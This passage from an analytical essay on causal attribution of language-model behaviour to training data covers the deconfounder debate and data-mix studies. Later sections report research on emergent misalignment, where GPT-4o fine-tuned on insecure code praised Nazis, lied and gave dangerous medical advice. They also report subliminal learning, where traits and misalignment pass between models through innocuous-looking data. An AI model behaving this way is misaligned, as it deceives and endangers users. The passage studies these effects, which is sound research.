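With 99 causes, the regression estimates the effect of one cause by comparing units that differ in that cause and agree on the other 98. Units that agree on so many causes have almost the same value of the confounder, so the comparison is nearly free of confounding. When all the causes are raised together, no other causes remain to keep the confounder nearly constant. Units in which every cause is higher by one usually have a higher confounder too, and the regression attributes all of the confounder's contribution to the causes.

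Suppose developers changed their data mix the way one standard deviation more curation effort changes it, but without changing the effort itself. Forum text would fall to a tenth of its previous level, and agreement would fall by 2 points. The ordinary regression predicts a fall of 10.75 points. If there were 500 domains with loadings like those of the original five, and forum text were still the only one with an effect, the regression would estimate that effect almost perfectly, at 2.03 points, but its prediction for the whole change of mix would worsen to a fall of 12 points.

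The formula also shows which effects we can estimate from five domains. Each error is proportional to the domain's loading, so the errors cancel for any change of mix that leaves ẑ unchanged. A tenfold increase in both forum and encyclopedic text is one such change, because their loadings are −1 and 1. The regression correctly estimates its effect as 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 points. Wang and Blei's Theorem 8 permits the same comparisons, between mixes with the same substitute value, and here the regression makes them without a factor model.

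### A confounder that affects ever more causes

Estimates of single effects become accurate only if the sum of squared loadings, Σₖθₖ², grows without bound as the researcher adds causes. Grimmer and colleagues call this condition strong infinite confounding. They show that pinpointing also requires it, because the remaining uncertainty about z vanishes only if the sum is infinite.

Adding causes does not help if the confounder barely affects the new ones. If the loading of the j-th cause is 1/j², the sum of the squared loadings never exceeds π⁴/90, or about 1.08. With s = g = 1, the error in the first effect then stays above 0.48 however many causes there are. Under D'Amour's scaling, where the loadings and true effects all equal 1/√m, the error is 1/(2√m), so each estimate is 50 per cent too large at any m.

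The deconfounder therefore requires more than the assumption about single-cause confounders. Suppose a common teacher model influences the amounts of text in three of the 1,000 domains, each with a loading of 1, and has no influence on the rest. This confounder is shared, so it doesn't violate the assumption. But with s = g = 1, the error in those three effects is 0.25, the same as if the researcher had measured only three domains.

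Grimmer and colleagues extend the equivalence to curved relations between the confounder, the causes and the outcome, provided that each cause has a constant effect and the causes determine the confounder. To estimate the effect of forum text, a researcher uses a flexible method to predict both the forum count and the agreement rate from all the other counts, then regresses the errors in the predicted agreement rate on the errors in the predicted forum count. If infinitely many causes determine the confounder, the remaining causes still determine it when the forum count is left out, so both predictions already include the confounder's influence. Any consistent version of the deconfounder converges to the same answer as this regression for any finite set of effects.

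A second theorem covers finite numbers of causes. If the causes follow a factor model with continuous distributions and the confounder's contribution to the outcome adds to theirs, the deconfounder does not converge to the true effects, except in special cases where errors cancel. Every cause contains noise, so ẑ always differs from the real confounder, and the difference is related to both the causes and the outcome.

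### Penalties and random draws

As the five-domain example showed, least squares has no unique solution when the regression includes a linear substitute ẑ and all the causes. Researchers who want to keep them all need a way to choose among the solutions, such as a penalty on large coefficients. Grimmer and colleagues find that with a finite number of causes, a ridge penalty, which is based on the sum of the squared coefficients, leaves some of the confounding in place and distorts the estimates of the true effects.

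The penalty also makes the estimate depend on the units of ẑ. In the invented example, suppose the researcher has plenty of data, uses a very light ridge penalty and scales ẑ to a standard deviation of 1. Her estimate for forum text is then 3.9 points. If she doubles the scale of ẑ, the estimate drops to 3.0, even though ẑ contains the same information. As she increases the scale further, the estimate passes the true value of 2 and falls towards 1.4, but she can't determine from the data which scale gives the true value.

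Wang and Blei's other solution is to draw random values of z for each unit from its distribution given the causes. Each draw equals ẑ plus noise, so it is no longer an exact weighted sum of the counts. But the noise is unrelated to the model's behaviour, so the regression gives the draw a coefficient of about zero, and the coefficients on the causes go back to those of an ordinary regression. Grimmer and colleagues prove that the error is the same as without the substitute, whatever the number of causes.

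Grimmer and colleagues observed something similar in a tutorial that came with the deconfounder's code, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a substitute built from two causes. The tutorial showed one simulated data set, in which the deconfounder's confidence intervals contained both true effects and the ordinary regression's contained neither. Grimmer and colleagues repeated the simulation 100,000 times. The deconfounder's interval for the first effect contained the truth 76 per cent of the time, mainly because it was wide, but its estimates of both effects were closer to the truth than the regression's in only 42 per cent of the repetitions. Its typical error for the first effect was 0.27, against 0.21 for the ordinary regression. Less noise brought back the collinearity, and the deconfounder's typical error rose to 16.6 at a standard deviation of 0.001. With more noise,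 the two methods gave nearly identical results.

### Leaving most of the causes out

A researcher can also avoid the tie by regressing the outcome on ẑ and only a few of the causes. Wang and Blei's Theorem 7 suggests this subset version, and geneticists use a form of it when they test one genetic marker at a time. With one confounder and one cause of interest, the large-sample error is

error in β̂ⱼ = −θⱼ · (Σₖ≠ⱼ θₖβₖ) / (Σₖ≠ⱼ θₖ²)

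The 2020 draft omits the minus sign from the general formula but includes it in the steps of the proof. With the minus sign, the formula gives the earlier result for a regression on forum text and ẑ, where an effect of −3 points from encyclopedias reduced the estimate from 2 to 0.8.

The confounder's effect, γ, does not appear in this formula. In the linear case, adjusting for ẑ removes the confounding, even with five domains. But ẑ is built from the causes, so it also picks up the effects of the causes the researcher left out. If all the loadings are equal, the method estimates each cause's effect minus the average effect of the others. A researcher who studied 100 domains with the same true effect would get an estimate of zero for each, whatever its size.

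Simulations by Grimmer and colleagues show the same pattern. In these simulations, the confounder had an equally strong effect on every cause. The table gives each method's typical error, averaged over the effects.

| True effects | Method | 3 causes | 50 causes | 200 causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 10 | Ordinary regression | 0.333 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| | Subset version | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
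| Random, with a mean of 1 | Ordinary regression | 0.333 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| | Subset version | 1.465 | 1.362 | 1.026 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | Ordinary regression | 0.333 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| | Subset version | 0.611 | 0.091 | 0.033 |

The subset version therefore needs an assumption about the effects of the omitted causes, which are as unknown as the effect under study. The assumption could be that these effects average to zero and are unrelated to the loadings, or that they shrink quickly as the list of causes grows. Genetics may come close to the first case, since most markers have no effect on a given trait and the rest can raise or lower it. A predictive check cannot test either assumption, because it examines only how the causes vary together, not how they affect the outcome.

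### Repeating the simulations

Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the papers and tutorials on the deconfounder. Several of the originals had reported results from a single simulated data set, so Grimmer and colleagues simulated hundreds or thousands. They also used more stable estimation methods and varied the settings.

Linying Zhang, Wang, Blei and colleagues designed two of the simulations for a 2019 study of health records. In the first, 1,000 patients take two drugs, and only the second drug has an effect. The error formula predicts that an ordinary regression will overestimate the effects by 0.12 and 0.16, and in the simulations it overestimated them by 0.120 and 0.160 on average. The original deconfounder was much less accurate, with typical errors of 0.69 and 0.90, because the near-collinearity made its estimates unstable. Grimmer and colleagues stabilised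 it with a ridge penalty, which reduced the errors to 0.03 and 0.15. But the penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which helped with the first drug because its true effect was zero. When they changed that effect to −0.3, the error for the first drug rose to 0.19, worse than the ordinary regression's 0.125, while the error for the second fell to 0.11.

The second health simulation has 50 drugs and 10 confounders. Both methods had a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for a regression that included the real confounders.

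The deconfounder did better than a regression on the squares of two causes in a tutorial where the outcome depends on those squares and the square of the confounder. Squaring ẑ introduces the product of the two causes, which carries information about the squared confounder and is missing from the regression. But a researcher who knows enough to square ẑ can also work out the right combination of the causes and add it to an ordinary regression. That regression matched the deconfounder when the causes were positively correlated. It clearly beat the deconfounder when they were negatively correlated, because the first principal component then follows the difference between the causes, while the confounder follows their sum.

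Grimmer and colleagues could not obtain the original database for the genetic study, so they used a simulation that Wang and Blei supplied, with 5,000 people and 5,000 markers. The two methods performed almost identically overall, and the deconfounder did slightly worse on the markers that actually affected the trait. This replication used only one of Wang and Blei's 11 kinds of simulated genome, so it does not rule out gains in the others.

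They also designed a new simulation to test the predictive check and found that the check did not reliably indicate when the deconfounder would perform well, either in absolute terms or compared with an ordinary regression.

### Stan Lee's cameos

In the best-known part of the critique, Grimmer and colleagues re-analysed Wang and Blei's film study using the saved output of the original factor model, so that differences in fitting could not affect the comparison. The actor with the largest estimated effect was Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, whose appearances in films based on his Marvel characters total 200 seconds. Casting him multiplies a film's revenue by an estimated 9.29 under the deconfounder and 9.31 under the ordinary regression. Across his films, the estimated effect adds up to $15.5 billion, most of the revenue of the Marvel films.

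When Grimmer and colleagues fitted the same kind of factor model again, Lee dropped out of the top five and Courteney Cox took first place, with an estimated 15.3-fold effect on revenue. In the subset version, Jess Harnell, a voice actor in the *Transformers* films, had an estimated 13.5-fold effect under the saved factor model. He too left the top five after a new fit.

The true effect of Lee's cameos is unknown, but an eightfold increase in revenue is hard to believe. Budget allows a more specific test. It is the kind of shared confounder that the substitute should contain, because expensive films can hire many well-known actors and studios spend more on films they expect to succeed. An ordinary regression that included budget gave much smaller effects. Lee dropped out of the top five, and the fifth-ranked actor's factor was 3.8, compared with 4.9 under the deconfounder. Some of this reduction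 could be overcorrection, since stars' fees are part of the budget and a star may attract further investment. This could explain a lower estimate for Tom Cruise, but it is unlikely to explain Lee's, since he only made cameos.

The film data also violate the assumptions in ways that adding more actors would not fix. Hiring one actor can influence who else joins the cast, and some producers repeatedly work with the same group. Because a cast is finite, it gives only limited information about the hidden factors behind a film.

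Wang and Blei do not appear to have published a formal reply. After seeing the draft in July 2020, they and Zhang released new code, including a version of the film analysis that adjusts for budget and running time. In the notes to their *Reference implementation of the deconfounder*, they thank Grimmer, Knox and Stewart for raising concerns and report correcting an error in how the smoking study handled the data held out for the predictive check. The smoking results published in 2019 predate that correction. None of these changes addresses the equivalence with ordinary regression. Adams and Hansen (2025), who work on a related method, list the critique among the contributions to a debate that Wang and Blei's revised assumptions of 2020 did not fully settle.

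### Two hundred models and many domains

The error formula gives the researcher with 200 language models a reason to measure as many domains as possible, so that when she studies any one of them, she can use the others to infer curation effort. But the proofs let the number of units go to infinity before the number of causes. With 200 models, each extra domain leaves less data for estimating the effects, and an unpenalised regression has no unique solution once there are as many domains as models.

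The table shows the trade-off for the effect of forum text, which is truly 2 points. It assumes that each additional group of five domains has the same loadings as the first five, and that agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points among models with identical counts. The figures come from the error formula and the standard formula for the sampling variance of a regression with normally distributed causes.

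| Domains | Error from confounding | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 190 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With 20 to 50 domains, the ordinary regression removes most of the confounding without a factor model, but its typical error is still more than half the size of the effect. With 150 domains, confounding is negligible, but the noise is as large as the effect.

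To use 500 domains, she would need a penalty or some other restriction. A ridge penalty is a poor choice because it shrinks the estimates least along the directions in which the counts vary most. Curation effort produces the largest shared variation, so the penalty would shrink the confounded part of the estimates least.

A factor model is another possible restriction, and it could make the substitute useful even though the substitute adds no information. Grimmer and colleagues conjecture that if many causes depend on a few hidden variables, and the researcher knows the right form of the factor model, learning how the outcome depends on ẑ may take less data than learning how it depends on all the causes. They had seen no simulation showing this gain.

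The restriction must leave enough variation in the causes once ẑ is fixed. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* that a flexible factor model can fit the causes well and still produce a substitute that reproduces them too closely, destroys overlap or picks up variation in a single cause. They propose priors that favour a few hidden factors, each supported by several causes. For the language models, such a prior would favour a factor shared by the forum, encyclopedia and academic paper counts over one that only copies the forum count.

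## Whether training data and training runs meet the assumptions

A prior that favours widely shared factors helps only if hidden factors shape many training-data features at once. The deconfounder also relies on premises about how developers assemble data and how a network responds to that data. An ordinary regression needs most of these premises too. The table shows how well each premise holds for existing models and for facts within one model. The assessments for facts rest mainly on reasoning, because the relevant experiments compared whole models.

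| Premise | Existing models | Facts within one model |
|---|---|---|
| Features are independent given the hidden factor | False for shares, plausible for token counts | Plausible for counts of mentions |
| No feature causes another | False wherever developers make one data set from another | Doubtful, because websites copy each other |
| No hidden single-cause confounder | Doubtful | Doubtful, though the training recipe cannot be one |
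| Hidden factors affect many features | Plausible | Plausible |
| Overlap | False for whole mixes, doubtful for single domains | Plausible for moderately famous subjects, false at the extremes |
| Effects add up | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The cause is well defined | False for broad domain counts | Doubtful |
| Units are independent | False | Doubtful |
| There are enough units | Doubtful | Plausible |

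### Shares that add up to one

Researchers often record a data mix as shares, such as 60 per cent web text and 20 per cent code. A larger share for one domain leaves less for the others. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that this has the same structure as a classical mixture experiment, such as one in which a food scientist varies the proportions of ingredients and records the taste.

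Because of this constraint, shares depend on each other even when nothing confounds them. The sum of the shares x₁, …, x_K never varies, so

Σₖ≠ⱼ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = −Var(xⱼ)

If a random draw sets the mix and treats all K domains alike, every pair of shares has a correlation of −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five domains. A factor model has to account for these correlations with a hidden variable, even though the draw involves none.

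No useful hidden variable can explain them. If the shares were independent given z, the variance of their sum would equal the sum of their variances:

0 = Var(Σⱼ xⱼ | z) = Σⱼ Var(xⱼ | z)

Variances cannot be negative, so each one must be zero, and z must fix every share exactly. This is the useless factor model in which z contains every cause. The proof no longer applies if a researcher drops one domain, but in the lottery the other four shares still have pairwise correlations of −0.25.

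The token counts in the invented example of 200 models are better causes. Developers use different total numbers of tokens, so more forum text need not mean less code. The counts then share a real hidden factor, the size of the token budget. But if the researcher compares only models with the same total, more forum text must mean less text of some other kind. Counts of facts do not have this constraint, because training data can include more news stories about Edmonton without including fewer forum posts about it.

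Shares also change what an effect means. Mao and Du start from a model without an intercept:

E(Y | x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ

Suppose βᵢ is 45 for forums, 35 for code and 20 for encyclopedias, in percentage points of agreement with false claims. Moving a tenth of the mix from forums to encyclopedias lowers agreement by 2.5 points, while moving it from forums to code lowers agreement by 1 point. Because the total is fixed, the effect of forum text can only be defined relative to the text that replaces it. The link that Liu and colleagues found between web-heavy models and poor TruthfulQA scores has the same ambiguity.

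### Features that produce other features

Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when the causes influence each other, as in a time series. Ordinary data preparation creates such influences. If a developer deletes web pages that duplicate encyclopedia articles, adding an encyclopedia directly reduces the amount of web text. Synthetic data can have the opposite effect, since adding encyclopedia articles increases the number of dialogues when a developer has a model rewrite the articles as dialogues.

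Suppose ten times as many articles would lower agreement by 1 point directly and by another 3 points through the extra dialogues. A regression on the numbers of articles and dialogues holds the dialogues fixed, so at best it estimates the articles' direct effect of 1 point. But if a developer adds articles and leaves the rest of her pipeline alone, agreement will fall by 4 points. The researcher can avoid this problem by treating only the original sources as causes, if the developer has documented which data came from which.

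Facts have a similar problem, because websites copy encyclopedias and news agencies. How often a fact appears in one source therefore partly determines how often it appears in another. Removing duplicates from the corpus reduces the number of exact copies but leaves paraphrases.

### Purposes and missing combinations

Developers choose data and training stages to serve the same purposes. A developer who wants a model to challenge users' false claims might add debate transcripts to the main training run and later reward the model for disagreeing. This purpose increases the number of debates in the data and reduces the model's agreement with false claims, but it need not affect the count of any other kind of data. It is a single-cause confounder, so the factor model can miss it, and the regression then attributes the effect of the rewards to the debates.

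Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, could rule out such purposes because they chose the mixes themselves. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model 512 times on mixes of five domains, drawing each mix independently and without looking at the pool of available examples or at any results, so ignorability holds by design. Developers of existing models routinely choose mixes in response to training or evaluation results, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues say that the causal reading would have to be weaker in that case.

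For facts within one model, the danger is text that the researcher did not count. Suppose capital cities get extra encyclopedia articles and appear in school quizzes, but get no extra coverage in news or forums. If the researcher counts the articles but not the quizzes, capital status is a single-cause confounder.

The premise that hidden factors affect many features has better support. When the features are facts, fame is one such factor. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied 52 open models from six groups, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and sorted the models' training data into eight domains. They found that the mix of domains varies in only a few effective dimensions, as a factor model requires.

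Among the models, however, the low dimension partly reflects the reuse of corpora. The Pythia models, for example, come in many sizes but were all trained on the Pile. A hidden factor for the corpus would group the models into a few clusters, which resembles the step function in Wang and Blei's Theorem 6. But estimating slopes under that theorem requires differences in the data mix within each cluster, and models that share a corpus have none.

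Reuse also leaves gaps in overlap. Thirty of the 52 models come from DataDecide, a suite of models trained on deliberately varied corpora. The variants that Hamidieh and colleagues list include one without code and one without code or mathematics, but none that keeps code and removes only mathematics. To find out whether code and mathematics reinforce each other, a researcher needs all four combinations:

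interaction = Y(both) − Y(code only) − Y(mathematics only) + Y(neither)

The listed variants leave out "code only", so any estimate of the interaction must come from models that also differ in other ways, or from the assumed shape of the formula. Hamidieh and colleagues call their estimates associations and describe them as sensitivities along the directions in which the observed mixes vary.

For whole training mixes, overlap fails if the features determine the hidden factor exactly. For facts, it fails when subjects are very famous or very obscure, since encyclopedias mention every world capital and hardly any village appears in a million sentences. Comparisons are safer among moderately famous subjects, whose counts vary more freely.

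### Whether effects add up

Theorem 6 and the usual linear regressions require the effects of different data sets to be additive. If they are not, a method that assumes additivity may mistake an interaction between two data sets for a hidden confounder. The best evidence on additivity comes from models trained on randomly drawn data mixes, because a confounder cannot cause a departure from additivity in those models.

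Some of this evidence favours additivity. *TiKMiX* (2025) tested 254 mixtures by adding up the separately measured influence of each domain, weighted by its share, and comparing the sum with the measured influence of the whole mixture. It reports that the two agreed closely enough to treat the outcome as a linear combination.

Mao and Du reached a different conclusion from 512 small models, which another team had trained on random mixes of 17 domains from the Pile. Each had a million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. Mao and Du added a term for every pair of domains:

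E(Y | x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here Y is the loss, so a negative βᵢⱼ means that two domains together give a lower loss than the sum of their separate contributions. Several domains that looked weak in the additive model became useful in combination, especially with web text. Both results can be right, since a curved surface is almost flat over a small enough range of mixes, but developers' mixes can differ by more than that.

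Hamidieh and colleagues looked for interactions among existing models. Their basic formula for the loss on one benchmark is

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·d^(−β) · Πₖ (uₖd)^(−γₖuₖ)

where N is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens and uₖ the share of domain k. L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A positive γₖ means that text from domain k lowers the loss faster than average. The domain terms multiply, so the effect of extra code depends on the rest of the mix even in this basic version. A second version adds a bonus or penalty for each pair of domains. The largest bonuses were for code with science and code with mathematics, and the clearest penalty was for mathematics with books. Yet the second version hardly predicted held-out models better than the first, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.912 against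 0.906.

To test the basic formula, Hamidieh and colleagues used it to predict the best and worst training mixes for three benchmarks, then trained new models of 30 and 150 million parameters on those mixes. The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. An equal mix of all domains should have scored in between, but it beat the predicted best mix on one benchmark at the smaller size and scored clearly below the predicted worst mix on another at the larger size. The formula therefore gets the broad direction of effects right but is less reliable about their size, which attribution depends on.

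For facts, the wide variation between topics that Elazar and colleagues found gives little support to a constant effect.

### Insecure code and the purpose behind it

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small data set. In this data set, users asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes that the users had not requested and were not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

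Betley's team used two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure replies, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect of the plain insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

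The second control is relevant to the assumption that the cause is well defined. A researcher counting tokens of insecure code would record the same amount for both data sets, yet the two had very different effects on answers to ordinary questions. "Tokens of insecure code" therefore covers at least two causes, and its average effect depends on how often each occurs in the models she studies. The same could be true of "tokens of forum text", which might come from a support group or a hostile argument.

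A later result complicates the contrast, because in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the stated educational purpose changed where the misalignment appeared but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational version with this model, using seven random seeds. Its answers to standard questions were almost never misaligned. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, an average of 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The corresponding figure for the educational version of GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent.

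#### Thresholds and the recipe

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 preregistered ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge and the cut-off, and can hide large shifts in individual behaviours. This is a problem for an attribution study, which needs an outcome that means the same thing in every unit.

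Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and used a separate model to score the completions. Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds.

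The effect also depended on the length of training and the learning rate. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger of the two, had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill after eight of about 40 steps but was not yet measurably more misaligned than its control. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill. The data were the same in each case. A regression across existing models would give such a data set one coefficient, which would average a large effect in a few models with no visible effect in most.

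Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without any cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When they asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent with a 20 per cent share of insecure code and 25.0 per cent with a 90 per cent share. If the effect were proportional to the share, the rate at 20 per cent would have been 5.6 per cent. On one question that offered the model a wish, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They repeated the runs at the key shares with six random seeds, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

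#### Earlier and later training

The order of training also matters, but a domain count records only how much of each kind of data a model saw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless data after the insecure code can reverse the misalignment. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, subsequent training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced it almost to zero on standard questions and to 0.41 per cent with the coding cue. Models trained on the mixtures above, which combined the same two kinds of data in a single stage, showed far more misalignment when the cue was present.

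*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that reversals can have a trivial cause. In its first experiments, models recovered almost immediately after a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in reply length, a feature few researchers would think to count. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Earlier data can also change the effect of later data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that went through an extra training stage, designed to contain later harm, before fine-tuning on risky advice. Outside the domain of that advice, one such model had a misalignment rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a matched model without the extra content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that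 increase or reduce misalignment when adjusted. They then searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on material from the main training run, although only retraining without those stories could show that they are necessary.

Adding a sentence to the training examples can also have a large effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found much less emergent misalignment when each example began with an instruction telling the assistant that it was malicious and evil. Apparently because the instruction already explained the behaviour in the examples, training changed the model's behaviour less elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues later found that harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, could bring the misalignment back in models trained this way.

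The insecure-code result also matters when comparing facts within one model. Facts are independent units only if text about one does not change the answers about others, but training on insecure code changed answers about unrelated subjects. Such an effect cancels out in the comparison if it shifts all the answers equally, but not if closely related facts affect each other more, as sentences about Edmonton might affect an answer about Calgary.

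These experiments changed the data on purpose, so they show how training can respond to data but not that any particular comparison of existing models is confounded.

### Traits that pass between models

Alex Cloud and colleagues described a second surprising effect in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

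1. Instruct a teacher model to love some animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the student trains on 10,000 filtered lists and then answers 50 questions about its preferences. As a control, researchers can train another student on numbers from a teacher without the preference. In the original experiments with number lists, the trait passed between copies of the same base model but not between models with different starting weights.

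Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had some extra outputs that nobody trained. A student with the teacher's starting weights learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student picked up some ability to recognise digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

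A short calculation shows why a shared start helps. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)δ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by

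s = η Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

and the overlap between the two movements is

δ · s = η Σₓ ‖J(x)δ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, provided both start from the same weights. If their starting weights differ, the outputs differ for other reasons as well, and the argument no longer applies.

#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In one Qwen model, a preference for wolves transferred most strongly at rank 32, where wolves appeared in 50.4 per cent of the answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. The rate was 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the standard introductory instruction that the student had seen during training. With full fine-tuning,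 which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained many students with varied settings and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

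| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them strengthened the effect in Pythia but not in OLMo. OLMo students with the teacher's starting weights but a different corpus also beat every control 37 per cent of the time, with a median gain of 2.1 points. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that made the students worse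 at predicting text. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer under full fine-tuning as well, so Nief and colleagues' result does not hold for every model.

#### Models trained on other models

Subliminal learning can violate the assumption that units are independent. If model B trains on text from model A, B's potential outcome depends on both developers' data mixes, Y_B(a_A, a_B). Under SUTVA, it would depend only on B's own mix, Y_B(a_B). Suppose A's developer uses a lot of forum text, which makes A agreeable, and B's developer trains B on A's solutions to mathematics problems. B may become more agreeable too. Because B's recorded data mix contains no extra forum text, a regression would attribute the change to the mathematics data.

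If A is outside the sample, it becomes a hidden confounder, like the common teacher model described earlier. The factor model can miss A if A affects only the count of synthetic mathematics.

Counting synthetic tokens does not solve the problem, because the count leaves out which teacher wrote them. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Two data sets can therefore look like equal amounts of the same harmless material but have different effects, so subliminal learning also undermines the premise that the cause is well defined.

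A model can influence another model's training without writing any of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probabilities of each next word. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs trained this way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also pass this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions a method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a biased teacher, so even data written by people could carry a model's influence.

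Like the work on insecure code, these studies are interventions, mostly with small models and preferences about animals. It is still unknown how much of the variation in agreement among commercial models comes from shared teachers. Researchers can reduce the risk by recording which models supplied text, scores or filters, and by grouping models with a common ancestor when they estimate uncertainty.

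### How many independent units there are

Families of related models contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose the 200 models come from 20 developers, each with ten models that share one data mix. If the unexplained part of behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 within a developer, the sample is worth about

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent models for estimating the effect of the mix. The earlier trade-off between confounding and noise, which favoured 20 to 50 domains, assumed 200 independent ones.

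Estimating interactions between domains requires still more data. Twenty domains have 190 pairs, so a regression with a term for each domain and each pair has 210 coefficients, more than the number of models. Hamidieh and colleagues had 28 pairs of domains and 52 models. They used penalties that push weak effects towards zero and shared the pair terms across 11 benchmarks, but their models came from only six groups.

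Facts are far more plentiful than models, and a researcher who studies one model can collect thousands of facts about different subjects. She also has to define her causes more narrowly than by domain. A mention could be a plain statement, a denial or a joke, and the experiments with insecure code give her reason to expect each to have a different effect. Splitting the counts this way uses up some of the extra data, but that is less of a problem for her than for a researcher with 36 effective models.

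## Extra information that can identify an effect

The researcher with 200 models still doesn't know γ, which measures how strongly curation effort influences agreement. She would lose overlap if she pinpointed each model's effort, but several other methods leave it unknown. They either use some further fact about the world to recover the effect or report the answers for every possible value of γ.

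### Two proxies for one confounder

Two proxies can be enough even if nobody knows how accurately either one reflects the confounder, as Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) showed in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. Let A be the cause, Y the outcome, U the confounder, and N and W the proxies. The conditions are

N ⫫ Y | (U, A)

W ⫫ (N, A) | U

N must be independent of the outcome given the confounder and the cause. W must be independent of both the cause and N given the confounder. These conditions still allow N to influence the cause and W to influence the outcome.

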